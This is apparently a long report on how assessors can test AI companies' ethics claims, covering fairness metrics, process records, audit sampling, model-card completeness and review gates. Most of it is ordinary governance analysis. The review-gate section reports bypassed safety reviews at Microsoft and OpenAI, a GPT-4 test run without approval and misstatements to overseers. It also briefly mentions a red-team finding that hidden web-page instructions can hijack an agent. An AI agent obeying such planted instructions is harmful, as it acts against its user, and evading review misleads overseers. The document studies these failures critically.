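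The scope of the commitments mattered as much as their wording. In July 2023 they applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so a signatory that never built one arguably had nothing to comply with. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would be enough to show it was met. The hypothetical company's definition of an "AI feature" needs the same scrutiny, because the company could most easily claim to review every AI feature by excluding some from the definition.

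### Using a metric or a statement

*Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (Wu, 2024) describes roughly two ways to turn a principle into something an auditor can check. One is to define the value mathematically and measure it. The other is to write a statement that documents and interviews can confirm, as an auditor did when it broke down the drug company AstraZeneca's principles.

A metric gives a definite result, but that result depends on which metric the company picks. Suppose the ranking tool shortlists 100 of 400 applicants under 40 and 30 of 200 older applicants. The rates are 25% and 15%, a gap of ten percentage points. Now suppose 200 of the younger applicants and 60 of the older ones were qualified, and everyone on the shortlist was qualified. The tool then shortlisted half the qualified people in each group, so the gap is zero. If the company allows a gap of five points,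 the tool fails by the first measure and passes by the second. The second measure also relies on somebody's judgement of who was qualified, and if past managers undervalued older staff, that judgement may contain the bias the company is looking for.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that reporting every possible metric does not remove the need to choose one and justify the choice. If the hypothetical company publishes both numbers and lets readers judge them, it still has to ship the ranking tool or hold it back, and it can't base that decision on both numbers because they point in opposite directions.

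Metrics also steer attention to whatever researchers have learned to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. About 90% of the measures dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The remaining 79 covered seven other principles, including dignity and responsibility. Of the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% examined the model or its output. A company that relied on these would learn a lot about its ranking tool's scores but little about what recruiters do with them. Rismani and colleagues also found little guidance on thresholds, so the company could not have learned from the literature whether five points was a sensible limit. Newer measures may fill some of these gaps.

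A statement can cover things that nobody knows how to count, such as whether the reviewer was independent of the team, but it loses other information. Wu points out that an auditor who starts from a fixed list of values may leave out whatever doesn't fit the list, including new risks. Auditors also tend to arrive after the developers have built the system, and the documents they read then rarely include the alternatives the team considered or why it chose the one it did. Metrics share the first problem. A company can avoid much of the second by writing its statements early and recording its decisions as it makes them.

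For the fairness review, the company needs to measure the gap in the ranking tool's results and state that a named person chose the measure and the limit before seeing the result, and gave reasons. An assessor can check that statement against dates and drafts even if she would have chosen another measure.

### When the meaning of a value changes

Several researchers think that teams rarely work in the order of the six steps, which begin with a value and end with a test, as if the company knew from the start what fairness required. Varanasi and Goyal described the practitioners they interviewed as producing values together, with people in different roles pursuing different priorities. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) object to the common image of a gap between principles and practice that a good toolkit could bridge, because it implies that the two are separate and fixed,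 and that work proceeds from one to the other. In fieldwork with three startups that were reworking their principles and practices, they found that the two were intertwined and that values changed with time and circumstances.

If a team's idea of fairness changes as it learns, a test written in January measures only whether the team still follows the idea it had then. By June, the team might fail the test because its understanding has improved. Three startups are too few to show how common this is, and a large bank may change its mind more slowly. But this is a problem for the procedure even if it happens only sometimes.

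The most recent evidence raises a harder problem because it concerns people whose commitment is not much in doubt. Much of the earlier research took place in commercial technology firms, where the pursuit of profit could explain why practice departed from principle. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They held the interviews between October 2025 and February 2026 and identify participants only by letters.

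N's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. N assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. E works with intelligence from the dark web and wants to combine as much data as possible, because investigators can find people who leave traces. E took privacy to mean protecting data already collected. K, who also builds tools for the police, thought that identifying individuals made a system far riskier and that human rights justified the resulting limits on investigations.

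All three could sign the statement "we respect privacy". An assessor who took it to mean "we store personal data securely and lawfully" might pass both N and E, but one who took it to mean "we collect nothing that could identify a person" would pass N and fail E. The result depends on the interpretation, and a team can be sincere without having the right one. As Do-Ngoc and Carmel put it, shared commitment "does not necessarily generate a shared understanding" of what responsible action requires.

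They also traced where a concern can get lost. Somebody may never notice it, as when a participant who analysed visa and travel records had almost nothing to say about racial profiling. Others noticed a concern but let something else outweigh it, lacked the money or authority to act on it, or left it to the courts or the customer. Some addressed it with a tool that nobody used. A claim that covers only the finished system would miss most of this. It would also miss good decisions that leave no code. For example, one team chose not to collect photographs of workers, even though frontline staff supported collecting them, because it judged the risk to the workers too high.

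The study relies on people's own accounts of their work, from a small and deliberately varied sample. The researchers neither watched anyone build a system nor interviewed survivors of trafficking. The study can't establish how often concerns get lost at each point, but the disagreement between N and E is enough to show that sincere people can disagree about what a value requires.

The objection rules out permanent claims but leaves room for dated ones. Each version of the company's commitment should record when it took effect, what changed, who decided and why. Similarly, ICAEW's example criteria for assurance on a code of behaviour require an organisation's description to include relevant changes to its policies and processes during the period. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think a checklist alone may be too rigid, which is partly why they would also have teams record the concerns they raised, the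 trade-offs they made and the alternatives they rejected.

Suppose the company's reviewers compared results by age, sex and ethnicity until the end of June. A customer then noticed that the ranking tool marked down people with career gaps, some of whom had been ill, and from July the reviewers also compared results by disability. The assessor should judge a feature released in May by the test in use that month. The assessor can judge separately whether the change improved the test and whether the company should have considered disability sooner, since its own statement of the value already named it.

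Dated versions also help an assessor tell whether the company changed a test because it learned something or because it wanted to excuse a failure. The July change followed a complaint, made the review stricter and applied only to later releases. If the company had instead narrowed its definition of an "AI feature" the day after an unreviewed one shipped, and applied the new definition retroactively, the history would show this. A company can also loosen a test in good faith. It might stop collecting data on disability because applicants found the questions intrusive. The assessor then has to read the reasons and decide whether they are sound.

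A revision history records which reading of privacy an organisation chose and when, but it can't settle whether N or E is right. It also won't contain a concern that nobody in the organisation noticed, so Do-Ngoc and Carmel want each team to involve the people affected while it is still defining the problem.

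## Keeping and testing process records

The records that Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend would give an assessor information that neither the code nor the finished product contains. But people who expect an assessor to read a record can write it to impress the assessor. An assessor therefore needs to know which records are worth asking for, how a team could produce each one just for show, and how to test the records it provides.

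### Records that bear on a team's values

Most of a software project's paperwork has little to do with values. The useful records document a choice between a value and something else the team wanted. The hypothetical company that sells hiring software could keep six kinds of these records.

An impact assessment sets out whom a planned feature could harm, and how. It can show that the team thought about people who never become customers, such as rejected applicants. It is also easy to produce for display, because anyone can fill in a template after the team has settled the design. An assessor should therefore ask to see the design from before the assessment. If the assessment of the ranking tool listed postcodes as a risk, because they can reveal ethnicity, and the next design stopped using them, the assessment probably influenced the design.

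A decision log records the date of each choice, the person who made it, the options that person rejected and the reasons. It may be the only record of a product the team refused to build. A team that wants to look thoughtful can pad the log with alternatives nobody wanted, but a serious alternative usually leaves evidence elsewhere, such as a cost estimate, a prototype or a colleague who remembers arguing for it.

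A risk register lists known risks, usually with a rating and the date when someone last assessed each one. It can show which risks the team worries about and whether it reassesses them. A company can copy a generic list from another firm and never update it, so ratings that never change are a bad sign. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative register of five risks. Three have no date of last assessment, yet the register marks two of those three as rising. An assessor who found this in a real company's register should ask how anyone knew that the risks were rising.

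Written dissent is valuable when the file also contains the answer. If an engineer objects that the ranking tool disadvantages older applicants, the answer should address the objection and come from someone who could have stopped the release. Gomez and colleagues suggest reading the minutes of the board and risk committee to check whether any deployment went ahead despite unresolved concerns or dissenting views. But a company can stage a mild objection that has a ready answer. More often, the file will contain no dissent, and an assessor can't tell from the file whether everyone agreed or nobody dared to object.

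Exceptions show how a team treats a control that obstructs its work. *When Does AI Augment Work* (2026) proposes a common record for workplaces that use AI agents, covering the points where people review, override or escalate the agent's work, the procedures for exceptions, and significant errors. A company can make its exception log look honest by entering trivial lapses and omitting serious ones. To check for omissions, the assessor can build a separate list from the delivery system's release dates and compare it with the log.

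Incident reviews explain what went wrong, why, and what the company changed afterwards. A review written for display tends to blame one person and recommend more training. The assessor should check whether the company carried out the remedy and whether the problem recurred. Sometimes evidence is missing for ordinary reasons. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, the company's routine deletion schedule had removed key data before anyone investigated.

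### The 2020 internal audit framework

By January 2020, researchers had combined many of these documents into one procedure. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) described an internal audit, called SMACTR after its five stages, that a company would carry out while developing a system and finish before release. The paper illustrated the audit with an invented consulting firm that had five AI principles and two clients. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

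| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors compare the intended use with the company's principles and ask whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors identify the people who build the system or feel its effects, and interview staff | Stakeholder map; interview records |
| Artifact collection | Auditors gather the product's documentation and note what is missing | Audit checklist; model cards, which describe a model's purpose, performance and limits; datasheets, which do the same for data |
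| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail and rate each possible harm by likelihood and severity | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers compare the findings with the principles and agree on remedies | Remediation plan; design history file; summary report |

The design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, is the process record most relevant to values. It collects the documents a reader needs to judge whether the team followed the company's ethical commitments while developing the product.

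The framework put the documents in a sensible order, so an assessor can use the ethical review from scoping to check whether anyone tested for the harms it predicted, and then check whether the remediation plan dealt with what the tests found. But the 2020 paper was a proposal with a fictional example, so it couldn't show whether engineers would keep about a dozen kinds of document up to date, or whether products would improve if they did.

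### What engineers make of the paperwork

Later research suggests that many engineers don't keep such files. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, some participants stored fairness requirements in task trackers, internal wikis, shared drives or code repositories. Many others reported no formal documentation and relied on meetings. Such a team may have no fairness file to show an assessor, even if it has discussed fairness every week. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of empirical research, reports that practitioners also say documentation is hard to maintain while models change quickly and can turn into a compliance exercise.

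*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) follows one attempt to do better at a startup that makes training and support software for industrial sites. The startup had about ten people in development and related roles, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer as well as a researcher on the study. The company was already certified under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Its products were not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare for stricter duties.

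The researchers drew 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight staff spent 90 minutes comparing them with their current work, suggesting ways to meet them and placing the suggestions on a chart of impact against effort. Their reactions depended largely on who they thought would benefit. They welcomed a logging system because until then they had relied on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors. They found that they already met the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and only had to document this. But they put technical documentation and formal risk management in the high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled "Money Pit", because they thought these mainly served auditors and regulators.

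The researchers then tracked three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks:

| Task | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install the logging system | About 32 person-hours | Engineers could trace what had happened when a customer reported an error |
| Check and document how the product discloses its use of AI | About 2 hours | No change to the product was necessary |
| Draw diagrams of the system's architecture | About 8 hours | Developers rated the value beyond compliance as "negligible" |

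So these developers cared least about the documents an assessor most wants. They said they thought about risk whenever they debugged, tested or reviewed code, but they found the formal process rigid and largely unrelated to that work. If other teams feel the same way, a thin risk register may reflect a dislike of forms more than indifference to harm, and engineers' code review comments may be a better source of evidence.

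Even the popular logging system did not provide enough evidence. It recorded which customer organisation had used the software, but not which person. The Act requires the logs of certain high-risk systems to identify the people who verified a result. Recording individual users, however, might have created a privacy problem.

Two participants wrote afterwards that they had begun to see governance as useful to the product. They were answering a colleague whose job was governance, in a survey that asked for their names, so they were probably being somewhat polite. Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. The study is too small and too short to establish that workshops lead to better records. It suggests that teams could, with little extra work, start from records that engineers already want and add what an assessor needs.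 The startup did something similar when it entered its governance tasks in the same tracker as its other work.

### Testing a record

Suppose the company hands over the fairness review of its ranking tool. The review is dated 12 May, and the tool shipped on 14 May. An assessor can ask five questions about the review.

One test of a record is whether the reviewer wrote it before the decision, which may have been made before the release. If the sales team promised the tool to a customer in April, a review on 12 May could have been a formality. A record written after the decision still has some value, since people often write up a meeting the next day, but its writer already knows how things turned out.

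Courts and regulators have long had to judge whether a record came from someone with knowledge of what it describes. A US evidence rule, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 803*, allows a business record into federal court as an exception to the ban on second-hand statements. Among other conditions, the record must have been made "at or near the time" by someone with knowledge, or from information that such a person passed on, and making it must have been a regular practice. The US drug regulator, the FDA, has a similar standard for manufacturing data. According to Duane Morris' *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP* (2019), manufacturers must record data when the work is done and link it to a specific person. A review signed "Compliance Team" would not meet that standard. The reviewer of the ranking tool should be able to explain which groups she compared and why.

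The assessor can check the date written on a record against the timestamps in the document's version history, the test log and the delivery system. Gomez and colleagues also suggest checking cryptographically that the version a company tested for safety is the version it deployed, by comparing digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file.

Auditors of company accounts have a related duty when a company passes them electronic information it received from outside, such as a purchase order. Under PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), they must test whether the company modified the information, or test the company's controls over it. The rule applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. An assessor of AI records has the same reason to be careful, because the team under review can usually edit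 its own files. A mismatch need not mean fraud. In a statement quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, the FDA attributed unreliable drug records to deception in some cases but "more commonly" to inadequate processes.

A credible process record should contain some inconvenient findings. A reviewer who looks hard at 96 features will find gaps, missing data and questions she can't answer. If all 96 reviews report no concerns, she probably wasn't looking. A company can plant a harmless flaw for the assessor to find, so it helps to check how each admission affected the company. An entry that delayed a sale is more convincing than one about a cosmetic problem such as font size.

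One test of a process is whether it changed anything. Gomez and colleagues would look for documented cases in which a company's safety framework stopped or materially altered a decision. Comparing submitted and released versions, as in testing a review's effect, also works here. One review that changed nothing is unremarkable, since the product may have been fine, but 96 such reviews would be a reason to doubt the process.

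Language models can now write process records while a team works. In *Agile V* (2026), a framework for engineering with AI agents, an agent produced six kinds of audit document as a by-product of the work, including a risk register and an explanation of the decisions taken. The paper puts the usual effort at three to five days per project, so this saves a lot of dull work, and the documents may describe the software accurately. But they don't show that any person weighed the options, and neither does an ethics section that an agent writes for a repository. Timestamps that the team can't edit and changes to the product are harder to generate on request.

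### How much a sample can prove

An assessor seldom has time to check every record this way, so she takes a sample. Suppose 96 of the company's 120 releases have a review record. She picks 30 of the 96 at random and finds that 6 are dated after the release. The other 24, or 80%, were on time. If that rate holds for all 96, the company reviewed about 77 releases in time (0.8 × 96), which is 64% of the 120.

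Six late records in 30 is 20%, but this estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 39%. If the true rate were below 8%, a random sample of 30 would very rarely contain six or more late records, and if it were above 39%, the sample would very rarely contain six or fewer. If 8% to 39% of the 96 records are late, the company reviewed between 59 and 89 releases in time, or 49% to 74% of all releases. The true interval is a little narrower, because the calculation assumes a large population and she has examined almost a third of the 96 records.

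The company promised that no AI feature would ship before a fairness review, and its control requires written approval. She can conclude without any interval that at least 30 of the 120 releases fail, because 24 have no record and 6 in the sample were reviewed late. Some of the 24 may have had a review that nobody wrote up. If all of them did, and in time, the share of timely reviews would rise to about 84%, but the company would need some other way to prove that those reviews were done in time.

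People easily read too much into a clean sample. Suppose none of the 30 records had been late. If 5% of all records were late, a sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). At a late rate of 9.5%, the sample would be clean 5% of the time, so 30 clean records would not rule out a rate of nearly 10%. To exclude a rate of 5% at 95% confidence, she would need 59 clean records (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), again treating the population as large. But only 96 records exist, so a clean sample of 43 would be enough to rule out five or more late ones at the same confidence.

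These figures are valid only if the assessor draws the sample herself from a complete list. If the company picks the 30 records, she learns only how good its best 30 are. She should also read the late reviews, because six from one team before the same trade fair call for a different remedy than six from across the company. A short script can check all 96 records when the test only compares two dates. Sampling makes more sense for questions that take judgement, such as whether the reviewer understood the product.

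### How complete published documentation is

Outsiders rarely see decision logs or dissent, so most measurements concern the documents that developers publish. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the newest large study. It covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. It uses an existing tool to turn each model's public information into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what the model consists of and where it came from. The tool also scores each bill's completeness out of 100. The average was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

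| Information | Share of the 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| A description of any kind | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

The zeros are hard to believe, because they would mean that none of nearly 98,000 models came with a statement of what it was for. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that roughly 60% covered uses for which the model was unsuitable. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. This may also explain the very low figure for meaningful descriptions. Their numbers are better evidence of what a machine can find in a standard format than of everything developers wrote. Still, the difference between the first two rows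 is a useful warning to anyone who checks documentation by counting the fields that contain text.

Popular models are more likely than others to have a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Across all models on the site, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67.04%, with a median length of about 238 words. But the safety sections in the popular models' cards often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no details of how the model had been tested or when it had failed.

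Among the 500 cards, a model's number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered. Who developed the model mattered much more, which suggests that cards largely follow house style. This limits what an assessor can infer from a card about the team behind a model. A thorough card may come from a conscientious team or from a company with a good template, and a team with a poor card may keep excellent internal records.

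### Cost and legal caution

Good records take time away from other work. Writing up the company's 120 reviews at two hours each would take 240 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. The company can reduce this by letting its systems fill in dates, versions and test results, so that people write only the options they rejected, the objections and the reasons. It can also ask for just a few lines on a feature that suggests meeting times and a full record for the ranking tool. Records need updating, because an out-of-date record can mislead an assessor more than a missing one. Updating them may take longer than writing the first draft, and the startup's developers called it a significant concern.

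Staff also have reasons to leave things out. If an engineer writes "this tool probably discriminates against older applicants," a rejected applicant's lawyers may later obtain the document. The company's own lawyers may therefore tell staff to raise such concerns by phone, or to send them through the legal department so that the company can claim confidentiality. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason, but people also leave out what seems minor or embarrassing.

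This caution is reasonable up to a point, but a missing record also carries a legal risk. Under paragraph 7 of the same US evidence rule, if a company regularly keeps a certain kind of record, a court can admit evidence that an entry is missing to show that the event never happened. A company that files records of 96 reviews but does not record the awkward ones may struggle to prove later that the unrecorded reviews took place.

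A workable compromise is to record facts, objections, decisions and reasons, and leave opinions about legal liability to the lawyers. An entry could read: "Shortlisting rates differ by ten percentage points between applicants under and over 40. We postponed the release. After changes, the gap was three percentage points." This entry contains a damaging fact but also shows that the company acted on it. The company should decide in advance how long to keep such entries, because deleting them soon after a complaint looks like concealment even when it isn't. The company can let an assessor read the most sensitive entries on its premises without taking copies.

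The assessor should ask what instructions staff have received about putting concerns in writing. If lawyers have told everyone to raise concerns by phone, a lack of dissent in the files is almost no evidence that people agreed.

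## Setting up review gates and judging whether they work

An engineer who raises a concern needs someone who can act on it, and a review gate is supposed to provide that person. Many companies have something they call a review gate, but how much it protects anyone depends on details that statements of values rarely include, such as which projects must go through it and who sets the reviewers' pay.

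### What triggers a review and what evidence arrives

The hypothetical hiring-software company has a simple trigger, because every AI feature needs a fairness review. A company with thousands of launches a year can't look closely at each one, so it needs a rule for picking the ones that matter.

Microsoft requires a "Sensitive Uses" review for any project whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Teams must also notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of such uses, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing with the OECD. A tool that ranks job applicants would clearly need a review, and one that suggests meeting times probably wouldn't. Including misuse in the rule helps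 because teams tend to describe only the use they have in mind. But the first person to decide whether a possible injury is "significant" is often on the team that wants to release the system.

A trigger can also depend on how capable the technology is. When security researchers raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4.1, CyberScoop reported that the company's policy on severe harms covered deployments with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards did not address. A new, widely used model can fall outside that wording. That limit is defensible in a policy about catastrophic risks, but customers can't take the policy as a promise to review every model for fairness or privacy.

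The reviewers also need evidence that could change their minds. For the ranking tool, that means the intended use, the sources of the data, the results by group for the exact version the team plans to ship, and any objections from staff. The order of the evidence can matter too. Dataversity's *Your AI Governance Isn’t Broken, Your Checklist Is*, a practitioner's account of piloting a gate, describes a tool for analysing customers' feelings that looked low-risk at first. The gate required the team to map its data before discussing the design, and the team found that customers had been disclosing health problems and financial hardship. If the team had classified the tool first, it might have chosen a lighter review. The author designed the process and tested it on only two systems, so this is more an illustration than a result.

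### Who reviews, and whether they can refuse

A company can assign reviews to a central board or to reviewers inside product teams. A central board can apply the same standard across many projects, and its members don't depend on the product manager for their next promotion. But it tends to be slow, and it may first hear of a feature when the team has nearly finished it. A reviewer inside the team knows the product far better and hears about ideas while they are still easy to change, but she has to delay the work of close colleagues.

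Large companies can combine the two. Microsoft has "champions" inside its product groups who help with daily work, and a central office that handles sensitive uses. A council above them meets quarterly under the company's president and its chief technology officer, and responsible-AI leaders also report to a committee of the board of directors. The hiring-software company could do this on a small scale by having a specialist in each team help fix problems and a reviewer from outside the team sign the approval. An assessor should ask who writes that reviewer's appraisal, because a reviewer appraised by the head of product is less independent than appears on the organisation chart.

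Some reviewers can only advise. When OpenAI announced a safety framework in December 2023, ETV Bharat reported that an advisory group would review risk reports and send them to the company's leadership and board at the same time. Leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Sending the reports to both makes it harder for executives to withhold bad news from the board, but the advisers could not stop a release. In September 2024, the company gave a separate committee independent oversight of its safety processes for developing and deploying models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body*.

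Advice can work if the decision-maker listens. An assessor can check this by looking at what happened after advisers objected. A veto needs checking too, because a reviewer may have the formal right to refuse but no way to stop the software from shipping.

Disputes need a named person to settle them, a deadline, and a rule for the meantime. That rule is easy to overlook, but it determines whether a feature ships or waits if a busy executive doesn't decide within, say, five days. Some companies set up a separate body for hard cases, as AstraZeneca did with its resolution board. Whatever the escalation path, somebody should test it. In one of the Dataversity pilots, the first live test sent alerts to a shared inbox that nobody was watching. The team found this before deployment, and most companies could run a similar test by sending one email.

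Every gate will also face requests for exceptions. A Dataversity article divides requirements into "blockers", which nobody may waive, and "conditions", which a senior owner may temporarily accept as unmet if there is a plan to fix them. According to the article, if every requirement is equally critical, projects stall or teams quietly bypass the gate. For the ranking tool, a missing comparison between age groups should be a blocker, and an unfinished help page could be a condition. Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. An assessor can then count how many exceptions expired without the promised fix. If most did, the company has in effect dropped the requirement.

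### What Microsoft and Google publish

Microsoft publishes more about its caseload than Google does. It received more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases from July 2025 to June 2026 and has processed over 1,900 since 2019, so roughly a quarter arrived in the latest year. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. In the same period, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases to a broader review before release.

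These figures measure how much work came in. In its account of the reviews, Microsoft doesn't say how many cases the reviewers approved unchanged, altered, delayed or refused, how long they spent on each, or how often an executive overruled them. It also doesn't estimate how many projects teams should have submitted for review but didn't. The unit is slightly unclear too, because Microsoft describes the 2,500 both as cases submitted for guidance and as releases it assessed. If a team submitted a case, took the advice and dropped the project, it is hard to tell how Microsoft would count it.

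Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy specific applications. The number of refusals would be more useful, but a low number would not necessarily mean that the reviews were lax. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the Sensitive Uses team as providing "hands-on counseling", and reviewers who advise a team for months may seldom need to refuse it anything at the end.

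The case studies in the 2026 report give more detail about what happens to a product. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, needed a Sensitive Uses review because it acts on the user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products, identified risks such as hidden instructions in web pages that hijack the agent. The developers added safeguards, including requiring the user's permission before the agent sends or changes anything. Microsoft then released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own records, went through the same kind of review, and more than 250 clinicians helped test it before a limited release to American adults.

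Both products plausibly became safer, but Microsoft chose the examples, and they don't show which changes the developers would have made without the reviewers. A smaller detail from the testing of an image generator is more persuasive. The developers found that the generator could add children to a picture when nobody had asked for any, so they made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. That made the product slightly worse for users, and a company indifferent to child safety would have had less reason to do it.

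Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the company's review gates by type. A launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while applications go through central expert reviews and several forums for particular kinds of product. The description doesn't include how many launches were reviewed, changed or refused. Google reports that one of its red teams completed over 350 exercises in 2025, but this figure counts tests rather than launch decisions. Google also published a report on why it considered its Gemini 3 model safe to release, so outsiders can examine the reasoning behind at least one approval.

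So neither company gives outsiders enough information to calculate an approval rate. They may have decent reasons, since a refused product can be a commercial secret and publishing a refusal rate might tempt reviewers to reject projects each year just to make the rate look respectable. These reasons don't apply to an assessor who works inside the company under a confidentiality agreement, so she should ask how many projects were approved and refused.

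### The test of GPT-4 in India

The best-documented bypass involves the Deployment Safety Board, a review gate that Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. In 2023, Microsoft described the board, whose processes dated from 2021. Models that reached certain levels of capability were to go through review before their first release, and Microsoft said the companies had used the process for GPT-4.

Roose (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that the board had not approved the test, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of strange behaviour towards users. He thought the companies' safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

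Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release, in early 2023. Microsoft reversed itself after the article appeared. Shaw said that, "after more research", the company had found that Bing ran a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Responding to the broader criticism from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company was proud of its safety record and staff could raise concerns through channels including an anonymous hotline. The copy of the story on the NZ Herald site still has the original denial, so a researcher who relied on it alone would get the central fact wrong.

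Microsoft has therefore confirmed the test and the missing approval. Shaw's statement does not settle whether the board had grounds to stop the later launch, or tried to. Microsoft's 2023 description was true in that GPT-4 did go through review, but an early version had reached members of the public before that. An assessor should therefore compare the date of approval with the first use by anyone outside the company, not with the launch announcement. The hiring-software company covers this by counting a trial with one customer as shipping. Microsoft also had to do research to find out whether it had followed its own procedure. If it had kept dated lists of tests and approvals side by side, it could have checked before issuing the denial.

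People who oversee a gate can also receive wrong information about it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, says that the company's chief executive told its directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. According to the same account, he also didn't tell the directors about the test in India.

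In May 2026, sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman described a similar incident. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. A short summary by AI Directory adds that she checked with the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board. This is one witness's account in a bitter dispute. If it is accurate, the review happened because she didn't accept a second-hand clearance, and an assessor should likewise get each waiver directly from the person who supposedly granted it.

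The trial also raised the question of whether a skipped review matters if the product turns out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said a board could not accept a skipped review even then. He was assuming the facts as Musk's lawyer described them. He is right on the principle, because the people who skipped the review didn't know the product was safe, and they may be less lucky next time.

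### Rushed and automated reviews

A review can happen on time but be too rushed to find much. Fortune (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the launch "didn't cut corners", although another representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the review, according to a Verge report that TechYes reproduced. Nine days may be plenty for a small update but too few for a model with new abilities, so it is better to judge a review by whether its findings could have changed the launch date than by how long it took.

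Meta went further and planned to soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents cited in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Until then, human reviewers had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before release. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it.

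Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both could be true, since a change in a high-risk area can itself be low-risk, such as moving a button in an app for teenagers. A former Facebook public policy employee told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work, though she wanted people to check it. Human review is also a weak safeguard when reviewers are tired and have too many trivial cases.

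A lot depends on how well the questionnaire separates low-risk projects from the rest, and on how many automated decisions the auditors check. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, automates 900 of the decisions, and wrongly treats 3% of those as low-risk, so that 27 changes miss the human review they needed. If auditors draw 50 of the 900 at random, they will find one or two of the 27 on average, and about 22% of the time they will find none (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). A company's claim that it audits these decisions is therefore much stronger if the auditors check 500 of them than if they check 50.

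Microsoft also uses a questionnaire. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns a set of requirements, with quality checks that the company added in the past year. As Microsoft describes it, the software determines which requirements apply, whereas Meta's would also give the decision. Both depend on product teams answering accurately.

### Reading a high approval rate

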